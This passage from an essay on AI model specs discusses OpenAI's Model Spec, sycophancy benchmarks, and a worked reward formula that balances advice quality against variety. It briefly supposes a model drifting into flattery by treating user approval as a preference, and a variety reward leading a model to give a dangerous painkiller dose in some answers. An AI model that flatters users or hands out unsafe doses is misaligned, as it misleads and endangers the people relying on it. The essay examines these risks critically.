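The examples in such documents also set norms. In the 2025 version, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The approved reply opens with sympathy, says that forgiveness is personal and can't be predicted, and offers general insights. The rejected reply assures him that she will forgive him if he is truly sorry. The approved reply is more honest, but it would probably count as both validating and indirect on the ELEPHANT benchmark. A model trained to imitate it could learn the same vague, sympathetic manner that critics find in AI-written advice.

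Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples added in 2026 because their answers are too obvious to help a model with hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It is easier to check whether a model follows rules, but character may be a better guide in situations the rules don't cover, such as that of the husband who times his wife's shopping trips.

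The 2026 revision drops most of OpenAI's detailed style rules and lets style adapt to users' preferences. That could make answers less alike, because one user might get a blunt paragraph and another a careful list. It could also bring back flattery if the model treats approval as evidence of a preference, although the rule against telling people what they want to hear guards against this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. A published standard is therefore evidence of what a company is aiming for, but only tests of the finished assistant can show how far it has succeeded.

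If post-training does make a model follow its standard, the standard can counter drift from web data, but it can also spread one company's norms far beyond its users. OpenAI placed the 2025 version of its Model Spec in the public domain, so any developer can reuse it. Developers who fine-tune on replies from OpenAI's models may copy its norms without reading the document, and some of those replies also end up on the web. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can help shape, and it has invited public disagreement with the new version, but it still decides which objections to accept. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that outside guidance is scarce, even though leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents.

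### Why variety and correctness need separate targets

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide what good advice is, and many questions have no neutral standard for that. Forum voters reward a firm verdict on a bad relationship, but a counsellor may think such a verdict reckless. Advice that leaves the decision to the user is not neutral either, since some people go to an adviser because they want to be told what to do.

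But some questions do have right answers, and a single training target can't serve both kinds of question. Suppose a developer rewards a model for the average quality of its recommendations plus λ times their entropy, the measure of variety used earlier, where λ sets how much variety counts. The reward is highest when each recommendation's share is proportional to exp(quality / λ).

Suppose λ = 0.2 and raters score four responses to burnout at 1.0 for negotiating the workload, 0.9 for finding another job first, 0.8 for taking sick leave and 0.2 for resigning today without savings. The model would recommend them about 50, 30, 18 and 1 percent of the time. That seems reasonable, because the model would still suggest all three sensible options and would rarely suggest the reckless one.

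If the developer used the same reward for a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, with a score of 1 for the correct dose and 0 for each of two dangerous ones, the model would give a dangerous dose about once in every 75 answers. Lowering λ enough to prevent this would also make the burnout advice nearly uniform. The developer therefore needs to check factual claims against medical evidence and reward variety only among recommendations that pass. Someone still has to decide which recommendations pass, but people with different views of good advice can often agree on what to rule out.
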